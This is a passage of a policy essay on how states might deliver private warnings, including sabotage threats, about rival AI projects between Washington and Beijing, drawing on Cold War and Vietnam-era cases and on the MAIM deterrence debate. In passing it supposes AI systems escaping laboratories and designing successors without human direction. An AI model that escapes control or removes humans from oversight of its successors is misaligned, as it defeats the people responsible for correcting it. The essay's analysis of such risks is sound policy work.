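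It is therefore unclear how much the 1965 warnings achieved. A Chinese analysis described in The National Interest's *America's Last 'Pivot' to Asia* credits Beijing with deterring a ground invasion of North Vietnam. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* (2009) argues that Beijing and Washington feared a war with each other and reached a tacit understanding to limit their involvement. If so, the warnings did more to help two cautious governments coordinate than to force either to change course.

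A Chinese warning to India in 1962 supports this reading. The Hindu, citing declassified Chinese documents, reported that three months before China attacked, a senior Chinese official told an Indian diplomat that China would take military action unless India stopped advancing its troops in the disputed border area. India did not stop. China had delivered the warning directly, so an unreliable messenger can't explain why it failed. India had also relayed the 1950 warning itself and knew that China had acted on it. A believable messenger and a record of carrying out threats may not be enough when the target badly wants to continue.

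### Leaks

Every government that helps carry a secret message can also leak it. Bundy's memo shows how quickly word can spread. On 18 May 1965 a North Vietnamese envoy in Paris gave the French a message about possible peace talks. By early June the French had told the British, who had told the Australians. The Americans had told South Vietnam, and the Canadians had read about it in American intelligence reports. A senator then raised the subject at a hearing. Bundy suspected that the French ambassador was spreading the story that Washington had missed a chance for talks, and he began drafting what to say if the message came out.

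A leak can do damage even when the message is trivial. In September 1963 an American columnist reported that Mieczysław Maneli, a Polish diplomat in Saigon, was carrying secret messages between North Vietnam and the brother of South Vietnam's president. Hershberg writes in *International Peace Initiatives* that Maneli had passed on little more than an interest in better trade, postal and cultural ties. But officials in Washington feared that South Vietnam would make a deal with the North and expel American forces, so they stepped up their plotting against the president. His army overthrew him in November.

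Maneli was not carrying a threat, but a leaked threat would also have the drawbacks of a public one, so both sides might harden their positions. The leak can come before the first conversation, as it did over Russia's space weapon in 2024. A sender should therefore write a warning it could defend if a newspaper printed it, and have a public statement ready that still leaves the target room to comply.

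### What the target does with the time

In June and August 1964 the United States used a Canadian diplomat, Blair Seaborn, to threaten North Vietnam with force if it kept supporting the insurgency in the South, and to offer vague economic aid if it stopped. The North's premier, Pham Van Dong, rejected the message. By August Hanoi had bunkers and reportedly had plans to evacuate people, according to *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 1*, part of a secret Defense Department history. But American aircraft had bombed the North that month, so the bunkers may have been a response more to the bombing than to Seaborn's warnings.

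When Seaborn brought another message in March 1965, Dong was "too busy" to see him, and a colonel received him instead. Seaborn came away thinking that Hanoi took the American air strikes as a sign of weakness. In its view, the United States knew it had lost the war and wanted a stronger position at a peace conference, so North Vietnam would do better to wait.

A target can also stall by agreeing to talk. Zhou told Khan that China and the United States had been negotiating for ten years without result, and that he could be patient over Taiwan because China was growing stronger. A government that was ahead in AI might likewise welcome monthly meetings about inspections because each month would give its engineers more time. The sender could insist that the work pause during the talks, which would give the target less reason to prolong them.

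A less patient target could use the time to hide, protect or finish the project. If the sender then did nothing, the target would have a more secure project and a reason to doubt the next warning. Even China's record in Korea did not make all its later threats believable. In March 1965, some officials in Washington were again dismissing Chinese and Soviet warnings as bluff until President Johnson corrected them, according to an ABC broadcast reprinted in Downs's *1965. Escalation of the Vietnam War* (2014).

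### Is it worth warning at all?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sender values stopping a rival's AI project at 10 and counts the effort, exposure and likely retaliation from sabotage as a loss of 4. Sabotage without notice has an 80% chance of success, so acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 4, or 4. If the sender warns first and the rival ignores the warning, the chance of success falls to 50% because the rival has had time to prepare, and sabotage is then worth only 1.

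Let *q* be the chance that the rival complies. Warning first is worth 10 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 9*q*. This is more than 4 only if *q* is above one third. If the sender thinks compliance is less likely than that, it should either act without warning, as the most determined senders do in Trager's model, or find a threat the rival will take more seriously.

The answer changes with the cost of acting:

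| Cost of acting | Value of acting at once | Value of warning first | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 + 7*q* | 43% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 + 9*q* | 33% |
| 6 | 2 | 10*q* | 20% |

As the cost of acting rises, the sender has more to gain from a rival that gives in, so it can accept a lower chance of compliance. But once the cost passes 5, the sender would do better to drop the matter than to act after an ignored warning, so its warning is a bluff. A rival that can estimate the sender's costs will realise this, and may be less than 20% likely to comply.

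The result also depends on how much a warning reduces the sender's chance of success. If the sender had so many ways into the data centre that a warning left that chance at 80%, warning first would be worth 4 + 6*q*, and it should always warn. The calculation assumes that a rival that agrees to stop does stop. If three in ten such promises were false and the sender never found out, a warning would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting a promise exceeded 50%.

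### After an ignored warning

Repeating a warning makes sense if the target may not have received or understood it. China did this in 1965 through a new messenger. If the target has plainly understood and refused, repeating the same warning mostly signals that the sender would rather talk than act.

The sender can go public, as Washington did after Burns's trip to Moscow in 2021, but that doesn't always make the threat more believable. Just before he saw Panikkar, Zhou said in a speech that China would not stand idle if its neighbour was invaded (China Mail's *China Not to Allow Invasion of Neighbour* (1950)), but American troops still entered North Korea. China's foreign ministry said much the same on 10 October, when the troops were already there, and they kept advancing.

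Other governments can join in a warning, as the Europeans did over Chinese arms for Russia, but they help most if they have something of their own to withhold. In 1950 Britain, America's closest ally in the Korean War, warned that China might intervene, and Dutch diplomats reported Chinese troops gathering near the border. Truman's advisers heard them but did not change the plan.

The sender can also escalate with a limited act. China fought a small campaign in Korea in late October and early November 1950, which *Washington Deterred* considers a probable warning. The Americans missed that too. Slantchev writes that in late November their commanders still estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese troops faced more than 440,000 UN troops. On 24 November MacArthur launched an offensive meant to bring his men home by Christmas, but the main Chinese attack defeated it.

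China's small campaign probably failed as a warning because China was still hiding the army behind it. A sender that briefly cut the power to a rival's data centre would have to tell the rival that it could do worse, which would mean admitting to an attack that might provoke retaliation.

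## Which channels could carry a warning about AI between Washington and Beijing?

In 1950 Zhou Enlai had to send his warning through an Indian ambassador. By late 2026 Washington and Beijing had several direct lines and had agreed to set up another for AI incidents. The AI line would probably be unsuitable for a threat, and the older lines have a poor record in crises. A serious warning about an AI project would more likely go through the leaders or someone close to them.

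### From Geneva to the White House

According to Fudan University, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. At a summit in Peru in November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, traces this agreement to the Geneva meeting, after which direct talks on AI safety stopped for two years.

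Talks on AI between the two governments resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on the subject (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected discussions within four to eight weeks on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, but the first session wasn't held until 20 September, during trade talks in New York (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

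At that session the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts this proposal with Trump's public position. On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. The next day the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel (an agreed line for urgent notice of AI accidents or misuse).

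The White House published the American terms in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
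| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are trivial, but the name could cause confusion. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still calls it AI. Trump uses the new term for AI of every kind. An American demand to stop a "super intelligence project" could refer to an ordinary chatbot or to a system that far surpasses people, so the sender would have to describe the system it objected to.

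### What came of the November round

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks. They also had not said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

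Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention the incident channel. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, though Xinhua reports nothing so specific.

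By early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate November session or said the channel was working. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised an online event for 23 November that was still about how the two countries were moving forward with both.

None of these agreements limits what either country may build. The promises about human control concern how armed forces use AI, so a government that objected to a rival's training project could not accuse the rival of breaking them.

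### Trade negotiators in charge

Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads it for China. They also run the trade negotiations. Li (2026) reports in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* that the AI dialogue is formally part of the trade consultations.

Both men are close to their presidents, so a message given to either would probably reach the top. Bessent also heads the department that administers American financial sanctions, so he could explain with authority a threat to cut Chinese banks off from the dollar. Chinese banks have changed their behaviour in response to such a threat before.

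The talks between Bessent and He would be a poor place to threaten sabotage. Neither man commands hackers or spies, and neither would normally be able to discuss the intelligence behind an accusation. The Chinese side might also see the demand as a bargaining move. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. If Bessent told He to halt a training project in the same week as negotiations over chips and tariffs, He could reasonably ask what Washington would accept instead.

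Trade negotiators might suit a sender willing to bargain, since they have plenty to offer in return for a halt. But if the sender means the demand to be final, it should use someone with nothing else to negotiate.

### Reporting an accident and making a threat

An incident notice and a warning can concern the same technology and still have almost nothing else in common.

| | Incident notice | Private warning |
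|---|---|---|
| Whose AI it concerns | Usually the sender's own | The receiver's |
| What has happened | Something has gone wrong | The project may be going exactly to plan |
| What the sender wants | Help, or at least no overreaction | A halt or a change |
| Who has to understand it | Engineers and emergency staff | The leader |

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, set out a design for the first kind of message after the Beijing summit. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Examples include an autonomous system malfunctioning and criminals stealing an advanced model. A project in which AI systems successfully designed their own successors would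 not qualify, even if it frightened the other side.

Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary and to carry only technical facts. The two governments would not use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy, and they would handle plainly hostile acts by states elsewhere. Karson and Koh also want civilian agencies to run it. In one version, the State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests American companies' models for the government. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, its main AI regulator. Notices could then reach technical staff without first going through political leaders, whereas a threat has to reach those leaders.

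Using such a channel for coercion could make both governments stop reporting accidents through it. A government that reports an accident admits that it lost control of something, which gives its rival a strong reason to demand that the work stop. If either government reported that a model had escaped from a laboratory and received an ultimatum in reply, it would be unlikely to report the next escape.

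However, the nuclear risk reduction centres that carried Obama's last warning to Russia about interfering in the 2016 election went on exchanging arms-control notices for years. Both governments wanted those routine notices, which gave them a reason to keep the centres open after a quarrel. The AI channel doesn't carry any routine notices yet. Karson and Koh recommend regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep it in working order, and these might also help it survive a misuse.

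A sender that delivers its threat by another route has a further reason to protect the incident channel. Suppose Washington privately threatens to disable a Chinese project, and a month later the project's data centre catches fire by accident. Chinese officials would suspect sabotage and need a quick way to ask Washington about it. An American denial would be weak evidence, since a saboteur would deny it too, but technical staff on both sides might be able to compare evidence about the cause. EconoTimes cites a similar concern from Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

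### The older lines

The presidents have had a hotline since the late 1990s, and the two defence ministries have had their own, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. Karson and Koh list the occasions on which these failed:

- In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered.
- In 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. Calls again went unanswered.
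- In 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China cancelled several sets of military talks and left the defence link dormant.
- In 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The defence link was dormant again.

Although China never formally suspended the defence link in 2022 or 2023, the link became useless because Beijing treats military contact as something it can withhold to show displeasure. In 1999 Beijing would not take a call from President Bill Clinton, who was trying to apologise, so it might well ignore a call that it expected to contain a threat.

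The defence link also requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. That is too slow if an AI system is attacking power stations, but it matters much less for a warning with a deadline weeks away. Armed forces can also make some threats more believable, since they would be the ones to carry them out. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum might make the link faster, but it would be less likely to make either side answer a call.

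For these reasons, a sender would do best to deliver its warning in person and before relations break down. A president who warns another in person, as Obama did in 2016, does not have to rely on aides to pass the message on. Trump and Xi have had unusually many chances to do this. They met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

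The current warmth between Trump and Xi makes it harder to guess how such a message would sound. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A threat after months of such talk would be striking but easy to doubt, particularly if Trump praised Xi in public the same afternoon. An adviser or a spy chief could deliver it less confusingly, but would first have to get a meeting with Xi or someone who reports to him.

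### Experts and companies

Former officials and academics from the two countries kept talking about AI while their governments did not. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have run an unofficial dialogue since October 2019 (CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). More than 30 people, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, attended a round in Dubai in November 2025. They worked through scenarios involving non-state groups and AI systems that behave inconsistently, and compared what each side means by "loss of control" (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025).

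That last exercise is useful to a future sender because a demand to stop work that risks "loss of control" will fail if Chinese officials think the phrase means a hacked server. Experts can discover the misunderstanding at a conference, years before a government needs to send such a demand.

Academics and former officials make poor messengers for the threat itself. A professor cannot commit a government to anything, and the listener has to guess whether a former official speaks for the current government. But an expert can ask what Beijing would do if a foreign power objected to one of its training runs, and take the answer home. Both governments can later say it was only an academic discussion. A CISS podcast discussed whether such dialogues are "merely talking", with a researcher from the Chinese technology company Alibaba among the guests.

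Companies have technical knowledge that diplomats lack, but contacts between American and Chinese companies are risky. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and other executives will probably be more careful about private conversations with Chinese counterparts. American companies have mostly appealed to governments instead. On 23 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for small agreements that every country could accept, then for ways to verify them, and finally for a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

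### The argument over talking at all

Supporters of official talks mainly fear a misunderstanding. An article published by CISS argues that the two powers distrust each other so deeply that either could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, want the two governments to start talking regularly before an emergency. The failed hotline calls partly support this view, but several of them failed even though Washington and Beijing had been talking regularly.

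Some American supporters of talks see them as a way to gain an advantage over China. Jeannette Chu, who used to handle export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, says that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is succeeding and failing, and help it understand vulnerabilities it might exploit (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Such knowledge would help a government preparing a threat, but the risk of its being used against China gives Chinese officials good reason to reveal very little.

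Sceptics in Washington worry more about being constrained than about spying. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accepts dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance". Others expect China to demand concessions just for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh think this danger is smallest when both governments are about equally afraid of AI accidents, and they see signs of that. Anthropic's powerful hacking model, Mythos, alarmed officials in both countries in 2026, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

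Equal fear of accidents would help the two governments use the incident channel, but it would help less with conveying a threat. Each could fear an escaped model and still suspect that the other's warnings were meant to gain an advantage. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could slow them.

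## How would a rival interpret a private warning about its AI project?

Suppose an American envoy tells one of President Xi's closest advisers that a data centre in northern China has begun a project in which AI systems will design their successors without human direction. The envoy says that China must halt the project by 1 March and admit inspectors, or the United States will make sure it fails. The Chinese leadership could plausibly interpret this message in at least six ways.

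| Reading | What would suggest it to Beijing | What Beijing would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A bluff | American laboratories doing similar work; no sign of preparations | Carry on and watch for evidence that the threat is real |
| A trap to slow China down | New chip restrictions; nothing offered in return | Refuse inspectors, or agree to talks and ask for chips |
| A sign that the United States is behind | Setbacks at American laboratories; unexpected success in China | Speed up |
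| Proof of spies inside the project | Details that only insiders knew | Hunt for the source and move the work |
| The prelude to an attack | A short deadline; intruders in the data centre's network | Copy the models to other sites and prepare to retaliate |
| Sincere alarm about a shared danger | Technical evidence; similar fears among Chinese scientists | Pause quietly and propose joint limits |

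Chinese leaders could hold several of these interpretations at once. The security services would probably look for a spy whatever anyone else thought, while trade officials might suspect a bargaining move and the project's engineers might insist that their work was safe. Some combinations are more dangerous than any single interpretation. For example, a government that thinks it is ahead and about to be attacked has reason to both speed up its project and conceal it.

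### Why Beijing might suspect a trap

When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway systems as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

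Sullivan was describing the other side's thinking, and he had an interest in explaining why the talks achieved so little. But the suspicion has an obvious basis. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, recounts how American controls on AI chips grew partly out of "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting the hardware it needs. Washington policymakers, notably Sullivan, combined this idea with a search for "choke point technologies". So Beijing had already seen a general argument for controlling AI become a policy aimed at China.

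A demand that only the rival stop would look to it like another move in the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple game to set out the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. The paper rejects that case, but many officials may accept it. In the game, each country gets 2 points if both race and 3 if neither does. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A Chinese official who saw the contest this way would notice that if China obeyed a US demand to stop while the United States kept racing, China would drop from 2 points to 0 and the United States would rise from 2 to 4.

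Beijing would be less suspicious if its own experts shared the fear behind the demand. Sullivan had the impression that Chinese officials cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI, so losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who joined the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that they were as uninterested as they claimed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reports that some Americans wonder whether China's talk of applications is cover for "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Beijing would learn from the envoy's message that Washington thought it had found such a program.

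Chinese attitudes have since shifted somewhat. After Anthropic announced its hacking model, Mythos, in April 2026, China's state media were sceptical at first but later called its abilities "unprecedented", according to the article *MAD problem*. Sullivan thinks Beijing now feels more urgency. Researchers at Fudan University wrote after the May summit that the two countries were developing a shared understanding of "bottom lines". None of this shows how Chinese strategists would interpret a threat of sabotage. Most of the published debate about MAIM, the proposal to deter AI projects with such threats, is American.

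### Signs of weakness and signs of attack

Chinese leaders would find it hard to believe that the United States was behind in general. In October 2026 Sullivan put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). But they might conclude from the warning that this particular project was further along than they had realised and deserved more money, since Washington would be unlikely to threaten to sabotage a failing project.

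A rival that takes a private warning as a sign that the sender is losing would be unwise to find this reassuring, because a losing sender has more reason to carry out its threat than one that is comfortably ahead. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, teams play governments and AI companies competing to build advanced AI. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying it, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Players risk nothing by attacking, so they may do it more readily than real officials would.

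Beijing could also decide that the threat was empty. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that fear of retaliation can deter a country from attacking a rival's AI project as well as from pursuing its own. If American hackers or missiles disabled a Chinese data centre, China could do the same to an American one, or something worse. The attack might also achieve little, because engineers could rebuild the data centre or move the training run. A Chinese leader persuaded by these points would let the deadline pass.

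Other evidence would make an attack seem more likely. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Chinese analysts presumably read such reports, and one who had read this one would take the envoy more seriously, even though a think tank's advice is not government policy.

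How Chinese leaders interpreted a private warning would depend heavily on what they already believed about AGI. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, even if they are wrong (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the paper in which he makes this point, gives conflicting views on how far AGI would change the balance of power. In the same paper, James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed country, because the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

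A government that agreed with Fearon would think the American alarm exaggerated and look for a hidden motive. A government that feared AGI would find both the alarm and an attack more believable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise that it won't use AGI to dominate its rivals. China's leaders would know that they could not easily make such a promise. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similarly bleak result with a one-round model of the American-Chinese race. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each has reason to sabotage the other.

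If Beijing expected an attack, it would copy the models elsewhere, tighten security and perhaps prepare its own hackers. A frightened government would harden its data centres whether or not it wanted to dominate anyone, although Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, would treat the hardening as a sign of belligerence. Washington would learn more from whether the research slowed down, but that is much harder to see than new guards and fences.

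### The search for the source

Beijing would want to know how Washington had found out, whatever else it concluded. No satellite could have shown that AI systems were working "without human direction", so the envoy's claim would suggest that Washington had a source inside the project or access to its network. Investigators would question staff, restrict access and replace suspect software.

This search could mislead Washington. It would slow the project for a while, and the Americans might mistake the delay for compliance. It might also cut off their source on the project just when they needed to know whether the work had stopped.

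Barnett and Scher point out that any arrangement based on threats of sabotage needs security strong enough to keep AI models away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disable one another's projects. A warning upsets that balance because it gives the target an immediate reason to improve its security.

### What players did in a crisis game

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a crisis game designed by the research institute RAND. The players advised an American president, and a facilitator acted as national security adviser. The players first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold amounting to AGI and asked the government for help.

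Players given the same scenario recommended very different responses. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even though the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

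The game suggests that officials would interpret a warning largely through what they already believed about AI. The players also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were technically realistic, and a government that received a warning would have to make the same kind of judgment about a project on its own territory. Nobody in the game received a foreign threat, so it can't show how often a government would comply with one.

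### An accusation that is hard to check

In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans had photographs of the missiles. Evidence about an AI project is usually much weaker, and Jason Ross Arnold considers this the main flaw in MAIM. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he observes that spies can count chips and data centres, but that progress may depend just as much on better algorithms, new model designs or ways of learning from less data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that had needed far less money and hardware than its leading American competitors.

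Arnold has three further worries. A breakthrough could come too quickly for intelligence agencies to detect in time. The work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. An agent close enough to monitor a project can also steal from it, so monitoring itself raises tension. For the same reason, Beijing might see a demand for inspectors as a demand to let spies in.

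Mistakes are likely in these conditions. Arnold imagines Washington seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Suppose China has 100 large data centres, two of which house projects to automate AI research. American intelligence identifies 90% of the real projects but wrongly suspects 5% of the ordinary data centres. On average it will suspect 1.8 real projects and 4.9 ordinary data centres, so nearly three-quarters of its accusations will be false.

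Chinese leaders who knew an accusation was false would have nothing to halt, and they would probably take the demand for inspectors as a pretext. But they might not know whether it was false. Companies do much of the AI work, so Xi's adviser might have to ask the people the envoy had accused. Gorbachev had this problem in 1990, when officials gave him a selective account of the Soviet germ-weapons programme.

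A true accusation would also be hard to address, because the computers used for the research may serve millions of ordinary users. China could stop the research and still be unable to prove it, since engineers might be running a copy of the system in another city. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so intertwined that inspectors could verify limits only by seeing many economic and military secrets.

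Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want governments to use inspections and checks on the location of chips to monitor one another's projects better. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a long-term aim, but it applies less well to the first warning, which would probably arrive before the two governments had set up any such checks.

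### What exactly is forbidden?

Wildeford and Delaney also object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because a country can approach a forbidden capability in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A defender of MAIM replied below their article that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be a clear enough red line, and that rivals could detect such a project in time to disrupt it.

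Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a rival would not know what to avoid if the threshold were as empty as "AGI".

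Warning a rival away from the power grid is deterrence, whereas the envoy would be trying to stop a project China was already running. A rival unsure of exactly where the line is can avoid crossing it by leaving the grid alone, but China's engineers would need to know what to switch off. If the envoy could not tell them, Beijing might reasonably decide that Washington wanted to stop Chinese AI research altogether.

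A shortage of time would make all this worse. If Chinese leaders expected the project to succeed within months, they could try to stall by asking for clarification. Washington could prevent that by setting a short deadline, but then Beijing would have little time to investigate the accusation and more reason to expect an attack.

### A Chinese warning to Washington

Suppose a Chinese envoy tells the White House that an American laboratory has begun to automate its research, and demands that Washington stop the work and let in Chinese inspectors. Espionage might not be the first concern, because American companies publish so much, including OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. But if the envoy quoted unpublished results, the FBI would start looking for the source.

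Washington would be most tempted to take a private warning from China as a sign that China was losing. The Los Angeles Times describes an American fear that Beijing will use its weaker position to win concessions. Officials think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and again when it negotiated with the Obama administration over cybersecurity.

Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticises the belief that the United States is in a race whose winner gains a permanent advantage, and that the only rational policy is therefore to go as fast as possible while denying China chips. A US official who held this belief would take a Chinese demand to stop as evidence that the policy was working.

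Washington might also dismiss the demand as a bluff. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. He thinks there is a 70% chance that Beijing would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he sees a 60% chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

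These are one researcher's guesses, and the last assumes that the sabotage has already begun. Washington would presumably be less likely to give in to a warning alone. The chance is perhaps below the one in three needed to make a warning worthwhile in the earlier example.

Even a president who believed the warning would have trouble complying. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to portray any concession as giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests that the government could attribute a slowdown to its own safety worries. But it would still have to persuade or compel a private company to stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Sullivan's warning in January 2025 that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, was developing outside government and security clearances. Executives, lawyers and investors would want to know why the work had stopped, and any of them could talk to a reporter.

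An American laboratory could also alarm Beijing without automating its research, as Mythos showed. For example, a company testing an unreleased model might find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, tell the US government, and then announce the discovery without revealing its methods or naming the algorithms.

Even if the company said that the public was in no immediate danger, a Chinese security official might suspect that American intelligence could soon read messages China thought were safe. In a private warning, China could ask for the names of the affected algorithms so that it could replace them, but it could not ask the company to undo the discovery. Washington would then have to decide whether China wanted to protect itself, to find and exploit the same weaknesses, or both.

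### Making a warning easier to read

The American envoy could have delivered a different message:

> We believe that AI systems at your northern data centre are training their successors without human review. Please suspend that work for 90 days from 1 March. The centre can keep serving its customers. We will suspend the same work in our own laboratories on the same day, and each side's inspectors will check the other's computing records. If your project continues, we will disable that data centre and nothing else.

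The demand is narrower, so Beijing can see that Washington is not asking it to give up AI. Washington and Beijing could make such a demand clearer by agreeing on some terms in advance. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. A sender could then use a phrase the receiver had already accepted. A narrow demand is easier to evade, as the trade in military components with Russia showed, but a demand that covers everything gives the receiver no way to comply.

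The message also specifies how China can show that it has complied. Computing records may be incomplete or forged, so inspectors would need an independent check, such as counting the chips and measuring their power use. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that AI could help with inspections. If both governments trusted the system, it could examine the records and report only whether the forbidden work had stopped, which would reveal less than a visit by foreign engineers. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies use distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks for military AI. That would help inspectors check weapons, but it would be less useful for inspecting a civilian company that was automating its own research.

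The offer to stop American work addresses the rival's suspicion of a trap. In the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, a joint halt raises each country's payoff from 2 to 3. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also relies on mutual restraint and assurance to keep the peace as superintelligence approaches.

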